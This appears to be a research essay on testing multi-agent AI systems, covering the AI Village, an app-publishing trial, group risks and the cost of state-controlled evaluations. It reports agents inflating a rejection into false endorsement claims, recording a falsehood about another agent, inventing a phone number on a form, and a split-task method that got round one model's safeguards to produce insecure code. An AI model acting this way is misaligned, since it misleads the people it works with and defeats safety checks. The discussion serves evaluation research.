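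Emergence AI's post gives another reason to doubt the idea. It describes sudden tipping points and warns that monitoring and then intervening may be too slow. The idea and the post's account could both be true if the signs appear days before the collapse, but five worlds are too few to establish either.

### The AI Village

The AI Village has no matched conditions. AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities, started it with four agents that ran for two hours a day. It had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent has its own computer, and all of them share a group chat, email and documents. The agents work on each goal for one to three weeks, and every few weeks they choose their own goals. They have opened merchandise stores, raised money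 for charity and tried to reduce global poverty.

An agent repeatedly summarizes its own memory. Each session begins with a prompt that contains the current goal, recent chat and the agent's memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file. When the file gets too long, the agent condenses it and continues from the shorter version. These summaries tend to preserve conclusions better than the doubts attached to them. The agents can search the Village's history, but they seldom do.

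During the poverty project, the agents built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and offered it to nonprofits. Heifer International, a charity, sent back a polite rejection that was probably automatic. The agents recorded the reply in memory as "social proof" that their tool was useful, to be mentioned in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, and that it had cut screening time by 90%.

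Corrections from people didn't always help. In a game that involved sabotage, the agents voted out another agent, Claude Code, after a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed technical problems.

A record like this proves that a group of agents can turn a rejection into an endorsement and repeat it to strangers. With the emails, chat and successive versions of the memory files, an investigator could also find where each exaggeration entered. That would narrow down the explanation, but it couldn't show that better memory would have kept the claim modest, because an agent trying to persuade donors might have inflated it anyway.

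The record can't show how often such incidents happen, because Kozobarich chose ones that make a point and nobody knows how many rejections the agents reported accurately. It also can't show whether newer models behave better, because the membership, goals, tools and running hours changed along with the models.

However, a researcher could turn the Heifer case into an experiment by giving many separate groups of agents the same polite rejection and the same outreach task. Some groups would keep the original email, while others would have only a summary, or a summary of a summary. Comparing how often each kind of group went on to claim an endorsement would show whether repeated summarising causes the error. The support company could run the same test with a customer's "I'll think about it".

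### Publishing one app

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) counts the Village among a growing number of "open-world evaluations". In these, evaluators give agents one or a few long, realistic tasks, step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability being tested, and read the logs closely instead of calculating a score. The category is not sharply defined, and some of the examples run in a sandbox, such as a project in which agents wrote a C compiler.

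The argument for such evaluations is that benchmarks can either overestimate or underestimate ability. They can overestimate it because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because they leave out the complications of real work. They can underestimate it because an agent may fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a CAPTCHA, or because evaluators can't afford a generous budget for each of several hundred tasks. For early warning of what agents will soon be able to do, an agent's best performance under good conditions matters more than its average.

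Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This was the first trial in their CRUX project, which later produced the research-paper run that Transect analysed. They deliberately kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and an agent program called OpenClaw, and it knew it was being evaluated.

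The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of where its login details were. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to sub-agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

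The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, which could not be seen from the outcome alone. It had asked for help with the login details but did not ask for a number. Kapoor and colleagues think their own instructions may have encouraged this, because they had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and one of its screenshots has visible formatting errors.

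Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this kind of study. It is very hard for others to repeat exactly, and it can't rank models because differences between runs may be larger than differences between models. When people help the agent, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the agent. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and any reading of them may miss something important. The internet also changes, so the same trial a year later would be a different test, perhaps with the answer already online.

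A single success also proves that an agent can publish an app, but it is weak evidence of reliability. At the 95% confidence level, it rules out only success rates below 5%. By the same calculation, if the billing agent gets through one realistic month without a duplicate refund, its chance of making one in any given month could still be as high as 95%. Open-world evaluations are therefore much better at revealing a problem than at showing that a problem is rare.

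### What benchmarks do better

Unlike open-world trials, controlled benchmarks let many groups run the same tasks and check each other's claims. They also allow repeated attempts, which help distinguish a reliable agent from a lucky one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge these strengths, noting that even benchmarks on which models score near the maximum can still measure efficiency and reliability. They also cite the statistician David Donoho's view that shared benchmarks have been the "secret sauce" of progress in machine learning.

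Control also makes it possible to find a cause. Agents in the Energy Society rarely chose sabotage when given the option, while many agents in Emergence World punched and stole constantly. The two studies differ in their models, instructions, goals and incentives, so we can't tell which of these explains the contrast. One more set of Energy Society runs could test whether adding a sentence that links violence to influence makes sabotage common. Emergence World has only one published run for each configuration, so even a large change there could be due to chance.

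The main complaint against benchmarks, that agents can be trained for the test, is also weaker for a company with a specific job to fill, because the test doesn't have to stand in for general ability. If the company tests agents on the support desk's own refund cases and keeps those cases private, doing well on them is close to what it wants. Open-ended trials are still needed to find problems the cases leave out. In the example of the invented phone number, it took a realistic trial to discover that an agent might fill in a form with false details. A benchmark can now test every new version on a hundred such forms.

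### Testing groups as well as single models

Whether evaluators use benchmarks or field trials, they also have to choose what to test. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that developers test their systems in isolation although those systems will soon interact, and that a system that is safe alone may not be safe in a group. Agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still conflict if the users' interests clash. Errors that are harmless in one agent can compound as they pass through many. A group may also be able to do things that none of its members can do alone.

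Their clearest example of a group's added ability is an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who tested a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them on writing code with security holes. Alone, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but harmless parts to the capable model and the harmful parts to the weaker one, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Testing either model alone would not have revealed this, and a better refusal rate on the whole task would not have prevented it, because the capable model never received the whole task.

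Hammond and colleagues also raise the most serious objection to group tests. Researchers are still far from being able to make even one advanced AI system safe, and groups of them are "strictly more complex", so on this view group tests are premature. For example, a tester who can't explain why one billing agent misread an invoice is unlikely to be able to explain why ten agents misread one another.

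The number of possible groups makes the objection stronger. Akkil and colleagues had four models and ten characters, which allows 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to assign a model to each character, and they published results for five of these assignments. The case for group tests is stronger if a model's behaviour depends on its neighbours, but we can then infer little about one group from another's results, and any change of model could make those results obsolete.

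Hammond and colleagues reply that better single agents won't necessarily remove the risks that come from interaction, and the split coding task supports this. The objection does rule out declaring a model safe with any group of agents, because nobody can test a million groups, but it is a much weaker argument against testing one particular group. The support company knows which three agents it will install, in which roles and with which tools, and a single-agent test can't show whether a bad note from one agent will lead another to issue a bad refund.

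With outside agents, the company can't know in advance which models its customers will use. Akkil and colleagues recommend checks that the software enforces regardless of what the agents decide. A payment tool could, for example, refuse any refund larger than the original charge. Their employer has a commercial interest in such checks, but their reasoning is sound even without the crime figures. The company can test the payment tool separately from the agents, and the test remains valid when a new kind of agent uses the tool.

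## What state control costs

A software limit on refunds is cheap to test because the test needs no history. Testing the agents themselves costs more, and the argument that it must cost much more has five steps:

1. An ensemble's behaviour depends on its state.
2. A fair comparison must therefore hold the state fixed or average over many states.
3. Realistic states take time to build.
4. Few results from one history are independent of each other.
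5. A tester who wants a precise answer must therefore pay for many whole histories.

### Objections to the argument

State can clearly affect behaviour but hardly affect the outcome being tested, so a tester has to measure its effect on each outcome separately. If the billing agent's replies are about the same length whatever the queue contains, the company can measure their length with a reset test and ignore history. It can't assume a reset test is enough for refund errors, because a rule in the queue may cause them.

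If the company cares about only one state, such as today's queue, a single snapshot of it is enough for a fair comparison, though the result goes out of date as the new version changes the queue.

Realistic states take time to build, but a firm whose agents are already in use may have them. A firm that sells the same support agents to 200 companies has 200 histories, and could copy a month of state from each for little more than the price of storage. This would remove most of the expense, but the firm's clients would have to let it use their customers' data. Copying doesn't help with a new product, which has no histories yet, or a company with one support desk, which produces only one month-long history each month.

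Results from the same history can also be nearly independent. For example, one forgotten-password ticket may have no bearing on the next, in which case each history provides many observations.

Finally, the company may not need precision. One history is enough to show that a failure is possible, and a few can reveal a very large difference between versions. The full argument applies when the company wants to estimate precisely how a version will do in future months.

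### A budget for histories and continuations

Suppose the company builds J separate histories, saves a snapshot at the end of each, and runs K continuations from every snapshot. Let A be the variance between histories, which is how much the true average score differs from one history to another. Let B be the variance between continuations of the same history. The mean of all the scores then has variance

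V = A/J + B/(JK)

If a history costs b to build and a continuation costs c to run, the whole test costs

C = J(b + Kc)

To reach a target variance V, the company needs J = (A + B/K)/V histories. Substituting this into the cost gives

C = (Ab + Bc + AcK + Bb/K) / V

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on K. One grows as K rises and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

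K = √((B/A) × (b/c))

Extra continuations are therefore worth more when histories are expensive or when continuations of one history vary widely. Medical researchers use the same rule to decide how many measurements to take from each participant. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives the example of a trial in which each participant costs 60 and each measurement 10. The trial costs 12,180 with one measurement per participant, 8,400 with four and 9,660 with eight. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per participant.

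In an invented support-desk example, A = B = 1, b = 15, c = 1 and the target variance is 0.05. The formula gives √15, or about 3.9, so the company should run four continuations from each history.

| Continuations per history (K) | Histories needed (J) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 640 |
| 2 | 30 | 510 |
| 4 | 25 | 475 |
| 10 | 22 | 550 |
| 20 | 21 | 735 |

A stateless test starts from empty every time, so it has no histories to build and no variance between histories. It reaches the same variance with 20 runs, at a cost of 20 units. Controlling for state costs 475 units, almost 24 times as much, and 375 of those units go on building histories.

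Any K from 2 to 10 costs at most 16% more than the best value. The cost depends much more on the variance between histories. If A were 0.1 instead of 1, four histories with ten continuations each would reach the target for 100 units. The company could also cut the cost to roughly a quarter by accepting twice the margin of error.

### Why one history is never enough

With a single history, the variance in the example is 1 + 1/K. A million continuations would reduce it to about 1, which is 20 times the target. Even 20 histories would be too few, because A/J alone would equal the target of 0.05, and B's contribution would push the variance above it. A single history also provides no estimate of A, so the company wouldn't know how far off its result might be.

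The same limit applies to medical and educational trials that assign whole groups to a treatment. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, show that a trial with too few groups cannot reach the desired chance of detecting an effect, however many participants it has. One example is a physical activity trial that measures 40 pupils in each of 30 Australian schools. With equal arms, a within-school correlation of 0.05 and the effect size they consider, their formula shows that 20 schools would be too few, regardless of the number of pupils in each.

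In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, first posted in June 2026, Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured how much variance repeated runs can remove. They tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise site. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in total. In the budget model's terms, a problem is a history and a repeated run is a continuation. Unlimited repetition can divide the variance by at most 1 + B/A, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling.

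The median ceiling was 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71 across the 14 models with consistent settings. Unlimited reruns of the same problems would therefore narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Repetition helps little because on about 80% of problems a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Counting every run as an independent observation would make the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

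These numbers don't transfer to ensembles because they come from single answers to coding problems at a temperature of 0.3, and few of the problems were of middling difficulty for the models. In the support-desk example, the ceiling is 2, so unlimited continuations could narrow the interval by 29%. The same method can still be used for ensembles. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, mainly to estimate the two variances. The company could run two continuations from each of six histories for 102 units to estimate A and B roughly. Those estimates would be good enough for choosing K but would leave J uncertain.

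### Comparing two versions on the same histories

If the company tests two versions on separate sets of histories, it spends 475 units on each, and the difference between their averages has a variance of 0.1. It can reduce this variance by restarting both versions from the same snapshots, because whatever makes a history hard for both then cancels out in the difference. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise advises comparing two systems item by item.

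Let D be the variance, from one history to another, of the true difference between the versions. Then

variance of the difference = D/J + 2B/(JK)

cost = J(b + 2Kc)

If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across histories, D = 2A(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. Eight histories with five continuations of each version then give a variance of 0.1 for 200 units instead of 950. Even with no correlation, the company would need only 567 units, for 27 histories with three continuations of each version, because the two versions share every history.

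Pairing measures the effect on fixed histories. To measure the total effect, each version has to build its own history, and the cost rises back towards 950. The company can recover part of the saving by sending both versions the same tickets, which makes their histories more alike, but only until customers start reacting to what the agents do.

### The number of populations

So far the model covers one ensemble. If ten agents can each run on any of four models, the number of different mixes is the number of ways to put three dividers among ten agents:

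13! / (10! × 3!) = 286

The 286 mixes differ only in how many agents run on each model. Testing them all at 475 units each would take 135,850 units. If it also matters which model plays which role, there are more than a million assignments. Adding a fifth model would raise the number of mixes to 1,001.

Testing every mix of models would be unnecessary if results for a few mixes predicted the rest. The simplest assumption is that each model contributes in proportion to its share of the population. Akkil and colleagues had ten survivors in each of the all-Claude and all-Gemini worlds and none in the all-Grok and all-GPT-5-mini worlds. Claude and Gemini together made up half of their mixed world, so the assumption predicts five survivors, but there were three. One mixed world isn't enough to tell whether the difference is due to chance. Akkil and colleagues advise testing models in representative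 mixtures. This reduces the number of tests but requires knowing which mixtures are representative, and an organisation that certifies a model for use alongside anyone's agents doesn't know that.

### What the units cost in money

Input tokens can cost 40 times as much on one model as on another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model for technical work at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday human behaviour, lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20.

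Suppose a month at the support desk uses 1 billion input tokens and 20 million output tokens. These amounts are invented, but agents do read far more than they write. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a multi-agent system that runs research experiments, output was 1% to 2% of input. If this month is the 15-unit history, the 475-unit test is equivalent to about 32 months of work.

| Model | One month | Stateless test (20 units) | State-controlled test (475 units) |
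|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $224 | $300 | $7,100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8,800 | $11,700 | $279,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, reading 90% of its input from the cache | $1,780 | $2,400 | $56,000 |

Testing all 286 mixes would cost about $2 million even if every model were as cheap as Luna.

The last row shows the effect of caching, which discounts text that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt. The row excludes the fee for storing that text. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial records, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon had the same list prices for input, cached input and output, but an attempt cost $0.62 with Sol and $2.45 with Argon. About three quarters of Argon's cost came from some 911,000 uncached input tokens per attempt, compared with about 4,000 for Sol. An ensemble whose agents keep editing a shared queue may also miss much of the discount,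 because a change near the top of a prompt removes the discount for everything after it.

Tests without accumulated history can be very cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026) estimates that a safety evaluation of seven agents, with about 1,000 separate attempts each, cost $1,500. Its token counts and prices give about $2,400, which is still only 35 cents per attempt.

Running a whole ensemble of short simulations can be cheap too. *Human Values Matter* (2026) ran 312 simulations of communities of about 16 agents, each lasting about 46 steps. The runs used 1.32 billion tokens, which cost about $3,737 at GPT-4o's prices, or $12 per run. At that rate, 25 runs would cost $300. *FutureSim* (2026), a long simulation that replays world events to agents, cost about $50 per run with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus, plus up to $50 for scoring. The researchers ran the most expensive models through subscriptions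 of about $220 a month, because paying by the token might have cost ten times as much.

Large evaluations with strong models are expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would raise that to about $320,000. Testing one agent on PaperBench, where it must replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. These benchmarks consist of separate tasks, so the figures exclude the cost of building up a shared history. Money is therefore a serious obstacle to testing long histories with the strongest models, but a minor one for short histories with cheap models.

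### Elapsed time and reviewers' hours

Spending more money doesn't always make a test finish sooner. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, needed 1,044 agent-hours for nine methods. Its 222 tasks are independent, so most of those hours could run in parallel with enough machines. But the days of a history must run in order, because day 20 starts from the state at the end of day 19. The company can build 25 histories in parallel, but if customers reply at their usual pace, the test still takes more than a month.

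Simulated customers who reply at once would shorten the month but make the simulation less realistic. The remaining limit is how quickly one model call can follow another. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts on background requests of 30% with a two-hour window and 40% with an eight-hour window. These slower requests suit a judge model that scores finished traces, but not a history of 1,000 steps that each wait for the one before, which could take 333 days at eight hours per step.

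Practical problems add more time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an evaluation of about 1,000 separate runs should take a day but usually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and several people check the runs flagged for possible cheating. A failure there loses only one run, whereas a crash on day 25 of a history loses 25 days of progress unless the harness has been saving snapshots. The model may even be retired before a slow test finishes, since a provider can retire a model within two months of announcing it.

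Someone also has to read the results. At the reading speed assumed for the CRUX run, one history of 20 million tokens would take about 1,000 hours to read. Checking 1% of each of the 25 histories would take 250 hours, or $15,000 at a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour. That is twice the cost of running the whole test on Luna, but only about 5% of the uncached cost on Fable 5.2. As token prices fall, people's time becomes the larger expense.

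### Cheaper designs and what they give up

Each of the following changes lowers the cost of the 475-unit test, but some change what it measures.

| Change | Cost in the example | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Use a cheaper model | 475 units, each up to 40 times cheaper | Results for the model it meant to use |
| Seed the histories | 80 units | Problems the agents would create themselves |
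| Branch all histories from one snapshot | 235 units | Most of the precision |
| Stop continuations early | 449 units | A point or two of accuracy |
| Predict the month from its first week | 165 units, after 885 to check the rule | Behaviour that starts late |
| Monitor after release instead | No histories to build | Protection for the first customers |

Cheaper models offer the largest saving, but they change the system under test, and nobody measured how much that mattered in Emergence World. The effect may be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task let the leading models handle cybersecurity tasks that would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours, up from about two.

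However, a higher price doesn't guarantee a better result. Hugging Face reports that on one web benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% of tasks right, while another that cost $171 got 42%. In *Video2World*, GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score at about $6 per task, while two other models cost about $14. If a cheaper model does the job, the company loses nothing by testing and deploying it. Cheap models can also simulate the customers or score the answers, as DeepSeek V3.2 did in *FutureSim*.

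**Seeded histories.** If writing an artificial month costs 1 unit instead of 15, the best design is 40 histories with one continuation each, for 80 units. The company could recover part of what seeding misses by first building a few real histories, seeing which kinds of bad notes occur, and then seeding many variations of those notes.

**Shared snapshots.** Restarting two versions from the same snapshots saves money without losing precision, but starting all the histories from one snapshot doesn't. Suppose the 25 histories share their first 20 days and then separate. Building the shared part once costs 10 units, and each branch costs 5 more plus four continuations, for a total of 235. If half the variance between histories arises in those first 20 days, that half never averages out:

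0.5 + 0.5/25 + 1/100 = 0.53

Sharing phases between runs saves more when those phases are expensive. *AlphaLab* checked how much its results varied with five runs that shared the first two of three phases. These runs cost $50 to $70 each, compared with $150 to $190 for a full campaign on the same model. Sharing can explain little of that difference, because the third phase normally uses 97% to 98% of the tokens. The five runs also couldn't show how much the first two phases vary, since they all used the same ones.

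**Stopping early.** *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains small classifiers to predict from an agent's behaviour so far whether it will succeed. For example, an agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error will probably fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of steps. About 95% of its predictions were right, and an agent's score changed by 1.1 points on average. On two other benchmarks, it saved 13% to 25% of steps.

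The support company would save much less. It can't stop a history early, because the notes an agent writes after finishing a ticket are part of the state. Cutting only the continuations by 26% lowers the total from 475 to 449 units, or about 5%. Shi and colleagues also learned from more than 21,000 runs with known outcomes across their three benchmarks, which a new support desk wouldn't have. Using fewer test tasks has a similar limit, because removing tickets doesn't reduce the number of histories a test needs. Hugging Face reports that testers can shrink single-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 without changing the ranking much, but agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

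If the first week predicted the rest of the month perfectly, each history would take 3.5 units instead of 15. Thirty histories with two continuations each would then be enough, for a total of 165 units. But the company would first have to check the prediction rule on complete months. Showing an error rate below 5% would require 59 correct forecasts, which would take 885 units. The rule would save more than that by the third evaluation, provided it still worked for each new version. A version that writes different notes could easily break it. AISI has a similar problem with token budgets, and lists predicting the results of large runs from smaller ones as an open question.

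**Sharing results.** Hugging Face points out that companies, universities and auditors often pay for overlapping evaluations because earlier testers published only a score. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. If another tester had already published 25 suitable histories, the company would pay only for 100 continuations. But those histories would come from someone else's agents, and publishing them could expose customers' data or let later models train on the test.

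**Monitoring after release.** A live desk builds its history while doing useful work, so the company pays only for logging and review, but any mistakes affect real customers. One desk also provides only one history, with no second version to compare it against. Monitoring covers changes that no test before release can, such as a silent model update on day 17. It is safest when the company can catch and reverse mistakes quickly, as with a wrong ticket priority. That may not be possible with a large payment to a stranger.
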